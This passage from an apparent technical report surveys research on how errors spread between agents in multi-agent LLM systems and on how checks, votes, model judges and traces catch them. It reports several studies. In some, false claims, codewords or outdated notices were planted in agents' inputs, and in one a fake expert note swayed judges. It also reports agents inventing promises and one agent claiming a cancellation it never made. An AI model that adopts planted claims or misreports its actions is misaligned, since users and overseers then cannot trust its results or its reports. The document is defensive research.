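The test with the outdated notice was more realistic. In five of six frameworks, every agent ended up repeating or relying on the notice, even though the systems included reviewers. In the sixth, an average of 89% of agents did. However, the notice was part of an agent's own instructions, which models normally follow.

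When the researchers inserted plain false claims as ordinary messages, the claims reached the final result in less than 12% of runs for almost every combination of framework and task. The exception was the MetaGPT framework on mathematics problems, where they did so in 47% of runs. Agents are evidently much less likely to accept a claim from a message than from their instructions.

### How a wrong figure becomes prose

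In a chain, each agent may rewrite an error in a form that is harder to check. Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, give an example in which a researcher agent reports Boeing's cost of goods sold as $71.2 billion instead of $63.1 billion:

1. An analyst agent calculates that costs rose by 8.3%.
2. A writer agent attributes the increase to supply chain problems.
3. A reviewer agent, which has no access to the company's accounts, approves the reasoning.

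To test the effect, they ran this four-agent chain on 140 questions about company accounts and altered 346 figures in the researcher agent's output. They changed dollar amounts and other large numbers by 15–40% and percentages by 3–12 percentage points. Each later agent saw only the previous agent's text.

GPT-4o, without access to the sources, then checked all four agents' texts for suspicious claims, and a simple program compared the numbers in the texts with the correct ones.

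| Text checked | Caught by GPT-4o | Caught by comparison with correct figures |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher's | 72% | 92% |
| Analyst's | 60% | 73% |
| Writer's | 53% | 65% |
| Reviewer's | 51% | 67% |

The largest drop came when the analyst turned the raw figures into growth rates and ratios. In the final text, both methods missed 24% of the planted errors.

Some of these errors may already have disappeared. When Singh and Pawar repeated the test with Gemini 2.5 Flash for all four agents, only 61% of the altered figures remained in the final report. The rest were lost along the way, although nobody checked for them. A wrong figure that disappears can still leave behind a wrong conclusion, such as "costs rose sharply", but Singh and Pawar did not measure how often this happened.

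### Checking messages between agents

In the same test with Gemini, Singh and Pawar compared a single check at the end with a check after each of the first three agents. Both kinds of check used the correct figures. When a check between agents found a wrong number, it gave the next agent the correct one.

| | No check | Check at the end | Check at every handoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered figures left in the final report | 61% | 58% | 16% |
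| Reports free of altered figures | 19% | 20% | 69% |

They conclude that the timing of a check matters more than whether there is one. But the comparison is unfair because the final check could only flag errors. It might have done much better if it could have sent the report back for correction.

In a third of the cases that the checks at handoffs caught, the next agent removed the wrong figure but did not insert the right one, which left a gap in the report.

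Singh and Pawar describe the chain as a Markov process, in which the chance of catching an error depends only on its current form. The three checks missed 24.6%, 48.3% and 89.3% of the altered figures. Multiplying these rates gives a predicted survival rate of

0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893 = 10.6%,

compared with the 16.2% they measured. They attribute the gap to differences in how the agents wrote the numbers.

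The study also found that the first check alone caught 75.4% of errors and all three together caught 76.9%, so 23.1% escaped every check. The later checks mostly caught errors that the first had already found. This overlap is a bigger problem for the formula, because multiplication assumes that the second check would catch about half of the errors the first had missed.

The third check's miss rate of 89.3% is also misleading, because it counts altered figures that were no longer in the text. Only about 85 of the 346 remained by that point, and the check caught 37 of them, or roughly 43%. The study is good evidence for checking figures early, before an agent turns them into something else, but it does not show that errors in finished prose are almost impossible to find.

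Xie and colleagues' defence also checks messages between agents, but it works on claims of any kind. It splits each message into single claims and compares them with a record of claims it has already confirmed:

- If a claim follows from the record, the system passes it on.
- If it contradicts the record, the system returns the message to the sender with the conflicting evidence and asks for a new version.
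- If the record doesn't settle the matter, the system either marks the claim as uncertain or looks for outside evidence. Its strictest mode verifies every such claim, while a cheaper one verifies only those from influential agents such as coordinators.

In MetaGPT, where plain false claims had spread most, this defence reduced the share of runs whose final result contained the claim from about 21% to between 0% and 4%. In most other frameworks, few plain false claims reached the final result even without a defence.

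The strictest mode used about 58,000 tokens for each usable result without the false claim, and the fastest mode used about 21,000. When agents only reviewed their own messages, they used about 13,000. These averages include attacks in which the researchers disguised the claim, for example as company policy. Self-review was nearly useless against those attacks.

When the system identified false claims but did not block them, 3.1% of final results were free of the false claim, hardly more than the 2.2% with no defence.

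### When later agents correct the error

Agents make errors of their own as well as passing them on. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) studied the mistakes that models make on their own. They ran 500 chains of two or three agents on ten general topics, such as DNA, vaccines and the Roman Empire. They scored each answer for hallucination from 0 to 1 (lower is better) by comparing it with reference facts and having a model judge each claim.

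| Chain | Hallucination score, first agent | Hallucination score, last agent | Accuracy, first agent | Accuracy, last agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents | 0.413 | 0.345 | 0.795 | 0.790 |
| Three agents | 0.422 | 0.272 | 0.789 | 0.769 |

The researchers also followed individual claims from one agent to the next. The next agent corrected 35% of them, weakened 19%, left 21% as wrong as before, and made 7% worse. It deleted 11%, and in 4% of cases it damaged or removed a correct claim. These deletions and unnecessary changes help explain why accuracy fell slightly even as the hallucination score improved.

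Part of the improvement comes from the choice of models. GPT-5.3's average score matches the first position's, and Llama 3 70B's exactly matches the third's. The models were therefore evidently in the same order in every chain, so comparing the first and last agents also compares two different models.

A separate test that varied the order of the models helps distinguish the two effects. GPT-5.3 averaged 0.418 when it went first, but chains that ended with it scored 0.326 and 0.338. Chains that ended with Llama scored 0.263 and 0.271. Reading earlier answers seems to have helped GPT-5.3, while putting Llama last lowered the score further.

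Mazhar, Suri and Galhotra (2026), in *Trace-Level Analysis of Information Contamination in Multi-Agent Systems*, studied whether an error changes the steps agents take. They used 32 tasks with attached files and corrupted what the agents extracted from the files, for example by swapping table columns or blurring images. They compared 614 corrupted runs across three models with clean runs of the same tasks.

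The distance between two runs depends on the steps in each, such as a tool call or a handoff to another agent, and not on the wording. It is the smallest number of steps that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one run's list of steps into the other's, divided by the length of the longer list. Suppose the clean run reads a table, calculates and answers, while the corrupted run reads the table, validates it, reads it again, calculates and answers. The corrupted run has two extra steps out of five, so the distance is 2/5 = 0.4.

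In 40.3% of the runs, the agents took different steps but still reached the correct answer. These runs used a median of 1.5 times as many tokens as the clean run. In another 15.3%, the steps and token use stayed close to normal, but the answer was wrong. The retailer's old sales table would probably produce an error of this second kind, because the agents would make the same calls with different numbers.

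Ordinary variation explains little of the divergence. Mazhar and colleagues repeated clean runs of 20 tasks five times and found a median distance between runs of 0 and an average of 0.05. A change in the steps is therefore a useful sign that something has disturbed the agents, but a poor indicator of whether the answer is wrong.

### Why the studies disagree

The five studies start from different errors and count different things.

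| Study | Starting error | What the researchers counted |
|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | Planted errors in the agents' input | Differences from a clean run |
| Xie and colleagues | A codeword, an outdated notice or a false claim | Agents or results that adopted it |
| Singh and Pawar | Altered financial figures | Errors caught and figures left in the report |
| Jamshidi and colleagues | The models' own mistakes | Poorly supported claims in each answer |
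| Mazhar and colleagues | Corrupted file contents | Changes in the steps and wrong answers |

Agents can correct an error only if they have something to compare it with. Jamshidi and colleagues gave every agent the original question and all earlier answers, and the questions covered topics that the models had learned about in training. Singh and Pawar's later agents had only the previous agent's text, and a model is unlikely to have learned a company's exact costs in training. These designs would produce different results even with the same models.

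Whether models catch an error also depends on the kind of number. Singh and Pawar asked four models to find the altered figures in the researcher's text. The models caught 71–98% of the wrong percentages but only 49–86% of the wrong dollar amounts, which usually still looked plausible.

Stronger models helped in some tests but not in others. In the same experiment, the share of all altered figures that were detected ranged from 51% for Llama 3 70B to 87% for Qwen3.5-397B. But the most accurate of Yu and colleagues' three models lost 21 to 33 percentage points when an error reached the shared input. None of the studies tested the strongest models of late 2026 as agents, so the exact rates may not apply to those models.

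None of the studies starts from an execution error. If a chip fault turned the analyst's 15% into 51%, the wrong figure would probably spread much like one of Singh and Pawar's altered figures, since the other agents would receive only the text. A bug in the serving software could be worse, because it could affect the analyst, the planner and the buyer at once if they all used the same server. That would be much like the shared errors that did the most damage in Yu and colleagues' tests.

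The handoff also changes which checks can find the error. Replaying the analyst's inference on a sound chip would reveal the fault behind the 51%. The same check on the planner or the buyer would find no fault, because the analyst's execution error reached them as a content error, a wrong number that they processed correctly.

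## Checking results with repeated runs, votes and model judges

Replaying the buyer's inference cannot expose a wrong growth rate from the analyst, so developers have to check the figure itself. Sometimes they can do this with a program. Otherwise, they can repeat the step and compare the answers, take a vote across several runs, or have a second model judge the result.

### Checks that a program can make

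The retailer's software could recompute the growth rate from the two revenue figures as ($460,000 − $400,000) / $400,000 = 15%. This would expose the 51% from the faulty chip, the 8% from the serving bug and the 13% from the model's own mistake, without anyone needing to know which had happened. It would miss the 25%, because the software would use the same outdated table.

Similar checks exist for code and formal proofs. A program can run an agent's code on test inputs and compare the output with the expected results. If an agent writes a proof in a formal language such as Lean, a proof checker can test every step against fixed rules of logic. These checks cover only what people have specified. Code can pass all its tests and still fail on an input that nobody tried, and a valid proof can establish a slightly different statement from the one intended.

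*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) tested how well fixed rules detect faults in agent runs at a simulated customer-support desk. The test set had 100 correct runs and 300 runs with one planted fault each. Eight rules, such as "confirm eligibility before a refund", caught every fault of four types and raised no false alarms. They missed every fault of the other two types, in which the agent either looked up the order again instead of reading the refund policy or added an invented promise to its reply.

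A ninth rule, which required tools to be called in a set order, caught all the missed policy checks and flagged no correct runs. But when a real model worked at the desk, this rule flagged 27 of the 47 runs that the other eight had passed. Some of those runs may have contained real faults, but a rule that flags more than half of apparently sound runs is hard to use.

### Running a step twice

If two runs give different growth rates, at least one is wrong. If they agree, both may be wrong. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the probability that two checkers accept the same false claim:

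p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂)).

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the checkers' error rates on false claims, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If each accepts 10% of false claims and their errors are independent, both accept 1% of them. At a correlation of 0.36, both accept 4.2%. At a correlation of 1, both accept 10%, the same as one checker alone.

Repeated runs of one model can be close to that last case. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed data in which GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, answered difficult science questions 50 times each. In 77% of cases, at least 80% of the runs chose the same answer, and in 48% of those cases that answer was wrong. When the smaller GPT-4.1 mini reasoned step by step, its high-agreement answers were wrong 28% of the time.

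### Voting until one answer leads

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) shows how well voting can work when mistakes are mostly random. Its system, MAKER, gives each step of a task to a separate agent and samples answers until one leads every other by *k* votes.

Suppose only two answers compete, and each vote is correct with probability *p*. Any sequence of votes that puts the correct answer *k* ahead has a mirror image in which the wrong answer wins. The original sequence has *k* more correct votes than wrong ones, so it is (p/(1 − p))ᵏ times as likely as its mirror image. The step therefore succeeds with probability

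1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

At *p* = 0.99, each extra vote of lead makes an error about 99 times less likely:

| Required lead, *k* | Average votes per step | Chance of a million correct steps | Steps possible with 90% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | Practically 0 | 10 |
| 2 | 2.0 | Practically 0 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 3.1 | 36% | 100,000 |
| 4 | 4.1 | 99% | 10 million |

The votes needed per step grow only with the logarithm of the number of steps. For *s* steps and a target success rate *t*, the smallest sufficient lead is

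k = ln(t^(−1/s) − 1) / ln((1 − p)/p), rounded up.

When votes are less accurate, each step needs more of them. At *p* = 0.9, a 90% chance of completing a million steps requires a lead of 8 votes and about ten votes per step.

Voting makes an error more likely if the wrong answer is more common than the right one. If the retailer's model divided by the wrong quarter 60% of the time, a single run would be right 40% of the time, but a vote with *k* = 3 would be right only 23% of the time.

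### Why MAKER's steps are small

Meyerson and colleagues tested MAKER on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves. Each agent received the strategy, the previous move and the current position, and returned one move and the new position. With GPT-4.1 mini and *k* = 3, the system made every move correctly.

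Votes count together only if their answers match exactly, which happens less often when each agent writes more moves at once. By the researchers' formula, having each agent write 1,000 moves instead of one would make the whole task roughly 10,000 times as expensive.

The system also discarded answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens. Answers over about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. Discarding these answers mattered mainly because their errors tended to recur on the same steps.

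The votes were still not completely independent. When the researchers ran 10,000 randomly chosen steps twice, no step went wrong both times. But at that error rate each run would contain only about ten mistakes, so the test could easily miss a few unusually hard steps. The full run had one such step, which took 18 votes. In the wrong answers, the model read the list of disks on one peg from the wrong end and mistook the bottom disk for the top one.

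A short program can solve the Towers of Hanoi, and the agents did not have to devise a plan. The method also worked on multiplication, where a version that split up the problem on its own solved every five-digit example and about 95% of the six-digit ones. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026), a model computed an MD5 hash, a kind of digital fingerprint for data, over 196 tool calls, with three votes on each operation. An ordinary processor checked every operation without correcting any, and its checks showed that the votes were usually right.

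All these tasks have steps with one exact answer. A step such as "recommend a product" has many acceptable answers, so deciding whether two answers match would require judgement.

### Different models, same mistakes

Ding's science questions and MAKER's moves call for different abilities. A model that misreads a list once will often read it correctly the next time, but a model that has learned a wrong fact will probably repeat it. Using different models would help if they had learned different wrong facts, but they have often learned the same ones.

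Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models' answers on two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. On the other, with 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, against 13% by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, but accurate models tended to share errors even across companies.

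Newer tests on other subjects have had similar results. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

Statisticians express this as an effective number of votes:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

where *n* is the number of voters and ρ the average correlation between their errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured a correlation of 0.39 among nine models from seven families, which makes nine votes worth about 2.2. Adding more models with the same correlation could never bring the total above 2.6. For three models that predicted share prices, *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) found a correlation of 0.96, so the three votes were worth 1.03.

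In most of these tests, the vote did worse than the best single model:

| Test | Voters | Vote correct | Best single model correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical relation between two sentences (MNLI) | 9 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| The same task with other sentences (SNLI) | 9 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| More plausible explanation (AlphaNLI) | 9 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| Colombian law | 15 | 84.3% | 90.5% |

The first three rows come from Kohli, who took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer, so some of the "errors" in those rows may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. A developer may not know in advance which model is best, and a vote at least avoids relying on a poor one.

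Voting cannot help with questions that every model gets wrong. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found that on open-ended questions, all the models fail together 2.5 to 8.3 times as often as estimated from correlations between pairs of models.

Choosing models from different families helps less than one might expect. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models with probes on their activations. With one type of probe, mixing families lowered the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The models' individual error rates mattered more than whether they came from different families.

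Varying the instructions given to one model is not an easy fix either. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) found that using a different reasoning strategy for each vote did not work on competition mathematics.

Some shared errors can be detected without knowing the right answer. Gorbett and colleagues asked models about pairs of statements of which exactly one was true, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If two models accept both statements, they have both accepted a false one. In the worst case, 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, and such contradictions alone were enough to prove that at least 11% were false. The method misses an error when both models accept the false statement and reject the true one.

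### When all the votes come from one faulty server

A one-off chip fault will normally corrupt a single vote, which the others will outvote, but a bug in the serving software can corrupt all of them. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) models this kind of problem with a hidden failure that occasionally affects every voter at once.

Suppose each vote is normally wrong 1% of the time, but a serving bug affects one step in 1,000 and makes each vote on that step wrong 90% of the time. A single run is then wrong on about 1.1% of steps. A majority vote of nine runs is wrong on about 0.1%, almost entirely because of the bug, and adding more votes on the same server will not lower that rate.

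Running the votes on servers with different chips and software should expose such a fault, because the healthy servers' answers will differ from the faulty one's. The system has to spread the votes deliberately, because repeated requests can keep going to the same faulty server, as they did in Anthropic's misrouting bug.

None of these voting studies compared votes from different hardware, so the benefit of using different hardware is unmeasured. It won't correct a misconception in the model itself. An outvoted answer could come from a faulty chip or just random sampling, and the vote alone isn't enough to tell which. If one server's votes lose unusually often, engineers can replay them on a trusted copy of the model.

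### Model judges of individual steps

A second model can judge steps that have no single correct answer. *AgentProcessBench*, by Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), is the largest of the tests discussed here, with 8,509 steps from 1,000 agent runs. People labelled each step correct, neutral or wrong, and two people working separately agreed on 89% of the labels.

The best of 20 model judges, Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning, matched the human label on 81.6% of steps, but it correctly identified the first wrong step, or the absence of one, in only 65.8% of runs. The judges that Fan and colleagues examined most closely tended to label too many steps as correct, which is worse for a safety check than labeling too many as wrong.

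For recall and false alarms, the support desk offers cleaner evidence, because every fault has a matching correct run. Mohammadi compared the eight rules with judges based on two small models, with 14 billion and 8 billion parameters:

| Check | Faulty runs flagged | Correct runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Eight rules | 67% | 0% |
| 14B model, sees only the request and reply | 61% | 33% |
| 14B model, checks every step | 86% | 0% |
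| The same, majority of three votes | 84% | 1% |
| 8B model, checks every step | 99% | 100% |

The 8B judge has the highest recall but is useless because it flags nearly everything. The reply-only judge's 61% is also misleading, because two thirds of the planted faults left the reply unchanged, and the judge flagged those runs exactly as often as the matching correct runs.

The 14B step judge caught every fault that left the reply unchanged, but it flagged only 18% of the invented promises, which the eight rules did not cover. Nearly all the promises it flagged had the same wording, an apology that offered a voucher. In one run, the agent claimed to have cancelled a subscription that appeared nowhere in the record. The judge checked all six steps, found the procedure correct and passed the run. Voting over three judge runs tripled the judging time without helping, because in 32 of the vote's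 42 misses none of the three had flagged the promise.

Planted faults may also be easier to find than natural ones. When the 14B model itself worked at the desk, the step judge flagged only 6 of the 13 runs that broke a rule or ended wrongly. It also flagged 4 of the 47 other runs. The agent and the judge were the same model, so they may have been prone to the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues similarly found that judges overrate less accurate models because the judges accept wrong answers they would have given themselves.

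*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) shows that a judge's error rates depend on the runs it reads, so rates measured on one agent's runs do not generally apply to another's. So none of these results gives a recall figure for a different agent or for the strongest judges of late 2026.

A judge's warnings are also useful only if a person or program acts on them. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied their company's food-ordering agent. In 100 test conversations, people found 23 defects and the automatic quality gate found none. In a larger set of 220 conversations, the judge noted a suspected bug in 125, but the gate reacted only to crashes and a few fixed tests and did not use the judge's output. The scoring form had no category for a wrong shopping cart or an ignored confirmation, so the judge filed 113 of its 114 notes on such problems under "brand voice".

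### When a judge follows an earlier verdict

A judge often receives someone else's opinion along with the work. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, tested four judges that could run code, query databases and inspect files. They added a false note saying that a domain expert had already reviewed the run and reached the opposite verdict. In the worst combination of judge and task, the note reversed 40% of the verdicts the judge had got right without it.

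One judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had moved correctly, then failed the run because the expert had failed it. In about 70% of the two Claude judges' harmful reversals, the judge investigated, reached the correct conclusion and then deferred to the note.

The effect depended on how the note was written and where it appeared:

- A note that stated a fault as fact had much more influence than one that asked the judge to look for it.
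- Confident wording had more influence than cautious wording, but even a reviewer's remark that they had "only skimmed" the work reversed about one correct verdict in ten.
- An expert's opinion counted most and an earlier model judge's least, though that still had a substantial effect.
- A note in the judge's instructions or at the end of the input had about twice the effect of one in the middle of the agent's run.

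Reversals were less common on programming tasks with tests the judge could run. Brown and colleagues suggest that easily verified results offer some protection, but they did not measure this directly.

The notes were verdicts about finished work, so the study does not show how strongly an agent's first answer influences a judge. But an answer such as "Growth was 15%" is a confident statement of fact, and those features had the most influence in the study. More thinking may not help, since in *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) models' answers shifted towards a number mentioned in the prompt, and longer reasoning did not reduce the shift.

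It is safer to give the judge the task and the data, have it calculate the growth rate itself, and let a program compare the two figures. The first answer then can't influence the judge, but this check still misses a mistake that both models make or an error in the data like those in Tao and Yin's tests.

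## Recording an agent's actions and tracing a failure to its step

If the retailer ends up with too much stock, developers have to work out where the wrong number came from. The order shows only how many units the buyer requested. To find the step that produced the number, they need a trace, a chronological record of what each agent received, produced and changed.

### What a trace has to contain

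A good trace lets a developer check each step against its inputs and run the step again.

| What the system saves | What a developer can do with it |
|---|---|
| Exact text the model received, including hidden instructions | See whether the agent had the right information |
| Model version, serving software, number format and GPU type | Set up a matching machine for a replay |
| Sampling settings and random seed | Repeat the same choice of tokens |
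| Tool inputs and the unedited result | Distinguish a wrong tool result from a misread one |
| Files, databases and accounts before and after each action | Restart the run from the middle |
| Earlier message or record that each value came from | Follow a wrong number backwards |

The last row describes where a value came from. Software can record this automatically when it copies a tool result into a message. When a model writes a figure itself, it may have to name the source, and it may name the wrong one. A program should therefore check that the figure appears in the cited source.

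Suppose the sales table covers two years and the analyst reads one figure from the wrong year. A shortened trace might look like this:

| Step | Component | Input | Output | Source of values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Analyst | Task: find growth in the second quarter of 2026 | Query for quarterly revenue | Task |
| 2 | Database | Query | Q1 2025: $345,000; Q1 2026: $400,000; Q2 2026: $460,000 | Current sales table |
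| 3 | Analyst | Query result | "Revenue rose from $345,000 to $460,000" | Step 2 |
| 4 | Analyst | Query result and step 3 | "Growth was 33%" | Step 3 |
| 5 | Planner | "Growth was 33%" | "Order 1,330 units" | Step 4 and the usual order of 1,000 |
| 6 | Buyer | "Order 1,330 units" | Order sent; open orders rise from 0 to 1 | Step 5 |

A developer can use the last column to trace the 1,330 units back to 33%, then to $345,000 and the query result. That result contains the correct figure of $400,000 for the first quarter of 2026, so the database worked and the analyst misread the table in step 3. The developer could not tell from the agents' messages alone whether the analyst had misread the table or the table was outdated.

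A developer can also use the trace to replay step 3 on a trusted machine and check whether an execution error caused the misreading.

### The OpenTelemetry conventions

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that defines common formats for recording what software does. Its basic unit is the span, a timed record of one operation, with named fields. The project's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* define spans for creating an agent, invoking an agent, running a workflow and executing a tool. For model calls, its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* add fields such as the model name, the conversation ID and the seed, if the request includes one.

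The conventions are still changing. Greptime (2026), a database company, lists changes in every release from 1.37 to 1.41. Version 1.38 added details of tool calls, and version 1.41 added workflows and a count of reasoning tokens. The conventions have since moved to a separate repository, where they still have "Development" status, according to TrueFoundry, a company that sells AI infrastructure software.

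A trace that follows these conventions can still lack much of what a developer needs:

- Software should not record user input or model output by default, so the text of a conversation is missing unless the developer switches recording on.
- The provider named in the record may differ from the company that actually ran the model. This matters because companies' versions of the same open model can behave differently.
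- The conventions appear to have no standard field for the state of a database before and after an action, or for the source of a value. The spans would show that the buyer acted after the planner, but not that the 1,330 units came from a growth rate of 33%.

Developers can add the missing fields themselves, but software from different companies may then record them in different ways.

### What failure attribution means

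Failure attribution is the task of identifying the agent and the step that caused a failed run. Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *StepFinder*, define the step by asking what would have happened if the agent had acted correctly. Let Z(τ) be 1 if the run τ failed and 0 if it succeeded, and let τ⁽ᵗ⁾ be the run with step *t* corrected and everything before it unchanged. The root cause of a failed run is then

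t* = min { t : Z(τ⁽ᵗ⁾) = 0 },

the earliest step whose correction would have turned failure into success. In the sample trace, correcting step 3, 4 or 5 would have led to the right order, so step 3 is the root cause and the analyst is responsible.

In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a different definition, the earliest point at which failure became inevitable. If a later agent was supposed to catch a mistake and missed it, they blame that agent. For example, if the planner was supposed to check the analyst's figures, they would blame step 5. An accuracy figure therefore depends on which definition was used to label the runs.

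### Four ways to find the step

#### A model reads the log

The simplest method is to give a model the log of the failed run, sometimes with the correct answer, and prompt it to name the responsible agent and step and give a reason. The model can read the whole log at once, go through it step by step, or repeatedly narrow it to the half that it judges to contain the mistake.

Obvious error messages can mislead a model that reads a log to find the step that caused a failure. *Who is Introducing the Failure?* (Ge, Xie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that had to find a figure in a University of Leicester paper. An agent searched the web with an inaccurate description and got the wrong results. The model blamed a later step, where an agent had tried to open a file and got a "file not found" error.

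#### Repeated runs are compared statistically

Ge and colleagues run a failed task several more times and look for actions that occur mainly in failed runs. This method, called spectrum analysis, ranks actions by how suspicious they are. A model first has to turn each log into a list of comparable actions, because agents describe the same action in different words.

One standard formula for the suspicion score is

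S = f / √(F × (f + s)),

where *F* is the number of failed runs, and *f* and *s* are the numbers of failed and successful runs that contain the action. Suppose six of ten runs fail. The analyst uses the 2025 figure in five of the failed runs and none of the successful ones, so this action scores 5 / √(6 × 5) = 0.91. All ten runs query the sales table, so the query scores 6 / √(6 × 10) = 0.77. Ge and colleagues' own formula also takes into account how often each agent acts and how often it repeats an action.

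This method needs mistakes that occur in some runs but not others. If every run uses the same outdated table, every run fails and there is nothing to compare. A one-off chip fault will probably not recur.

#### A step is changed and the run replayed

Replaying a task tests a suspected cause directly. Chen and colleagues have a model propose up to three suspicious steps and describe what each should have produced. To judge each one, they rerun the task up to that step, change the step's input to steer the agent away from the mistake, and watch the next three steps. Because they stop there, they test whether the agent's behaviour improves, not whether the whole task would have succeeded.

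A replay is a valid test only if it starts from the same state as the original run. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) saved 24 states from a simulated environment in which tools sometimes failed at random. Copies restored from the same state always agreed with each other, but they differed from the original run in 9 of 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time and in 20 of 24 when tools failed 20% of the time. They differed because the saved states did not include how far the random number generator had advanced. Once the saved states included this, every copy matched the original.

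The final result was the same in every case, so comparing only final results would have hidden the problem. Pakhomov and Nijkamp found that none of the replay methods they reviewed reported how closely an unchanged replay matched the original run.

Correcting only the text can also leave it inconsistent with what the agent has already done. If a developer restarts the retailer's run after step 6 and changes the growth rate to 15%, the supplier still has an order for 1,330 units. The developer has to restore the state from before the order and use a simulated supplier, or the replay may place a second order.

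#### A trained model scores every step

StepFinder scores each step and picks the highest-scoring one as the source of the failure. A small language model turns the text of each step and the name of its agent into lists of numbers. A neural network then reads the sequence forwards and backwards, and compares every step with every other. A step's score rises if the text changes abruptly at that point, and a small penalty for later steps favours early causes.

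The model that traces a failure to its step was trained on failed runs that a language model rewrote to contain a different mistake at a known step. On shorter runs, the trained model takes 0.6 seconds, compared with 2.9 seconds for GPT-4o reading the whole log.

*ASCon* (Jiang, Ran and colleagues, 2026) treats the steps before and after a suspected step differently, because earlier steps provide context and later ones show consequences. It also compares each step with the agent's role and other actions.

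### How often the methods find the right step

Shaokun Zhang and colleagues began this line of research in 2025 with Who&When, a benchmark of 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), the best automated methods at the time correctly identified the agent responsible for the failure in 53.5% of runs, but the step responsible in only 14.2%.

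Zhu and colleagues compared step accuracy on the benchmark's two parts. One contains 126 runs of systems assembled by an algorithm, and the other 58 runs, usually longer, of a system designed by people. AgenTracer uses an 8-billion-parameter model trained to trace failures, while CDC-MAS analyses cause and effect between steps. Zhu and colleagues took the figures for both methods from the methods' own papers.

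| Method | Right step, algorithm-built systems | Right step, hand-built system |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 15.1% | 4.6% |
| GPT-4o, whole log at once | 11.9% | 2.9% |
| GPT-4o, step by step | 14.0% | 7.5% |
| CDC-MAS | 36.2% | 18.2% |
| AgenTracer | 37.3% | 20.7% |
| StepFinder | 29.6% | 23.0% |

GPT-4o did little or no better than random choice. StepFinder did best only on the longer runs. Ge and colleagues report 29% for spectrum analysis over all 184 runs. StepFinder's two results average about 28% when weighted by the number of runs, and it does not have to repeat the task.

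Jiang and colleagues used a different benchmark, TracerTraj, whose creators labelled the runs automatically. ASCon found the right step in 63.3% of 790 test runs, compared with 52.7% for StepFinder. When the researchers tested both on Who&When without further training, accuracy fell to 20.1% for ASCon and 19.0% for StepFinder. The trained models had probably learned patterns specific to TracerTraj as well as general signs of a mistake.

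ASCon was more useful when a larger model used its scores. DeepSeek-V4-Pro alone found the right step in 22.3% of the Who&When runs, and in 43.5% when it also received ASCon's scores. The two seem to make different mistakes, so combining them helps, but together they still pick the wrong step in more than half of the runs.

### What complete traces add

The Who&When benchmark records what the agents wrote but not what they read. Chen and colleagues found that developers could not reliably identify the cause of the failure from such a log in at least 21% of its cases. They built another benchmark, TraceElephant, from 220 failed runs of three systems. A program between the agents and the model recorded every request and response, along with tool calls and their results where these were visible, and required no changes to the agents.

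The researchers then gave GPT-4o tools to search the traces and removed different kinds of information. GPT-4o also had the correct answer or test result for each task.

| Information available | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Complete trace | 66% | 30% |
| Without the task and system description | 57% | 23% |
| Without the agents' inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Agents' outputs only | 54% | 17% |
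| Complete trace and replay | 67% | 33% |

Complete traces raised accuracy in identifying the failed step by about three quarters. The agents' inputs were the most useful part of the trace because they show whether an agent received bad information or misused good information. Replay added only about six correct answers out of 220. Without the correct answer to the task, step accuracy with a complete trace fell to 26%.

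In Magentic-One, one of the systems, early mistakes were the hardest to find. Step accuracy was 8% for mistakes in the first third of a run and 52% for those in the last third. Early mistakes also have the most time to affect other agents, so attribution may be least accurate for some of the most damaging errors.

GPT-4o is an old model, and current models may do better. But *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) describes several benchmarks on which strong models still have trouble identifying the exact step.

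### Detailed records and privacy

The inputs that help most in tracing a failure are also the most sensitive, since they may contain customers' messages, passwords or company secrets. OpenTelemetry does not record such text by default, partly for this reason and partly because of the volume of data and the effect on performance. OpenObserve, which makes monitoring software, points out that engineers usually need the actual prompt and answer to explain a bad response, though they can usually fix a slow database query without seeing the data. In 2025, privacy rules limited Anthropic's engineers' access to the affected conversations, which made bad responses harder to explain.

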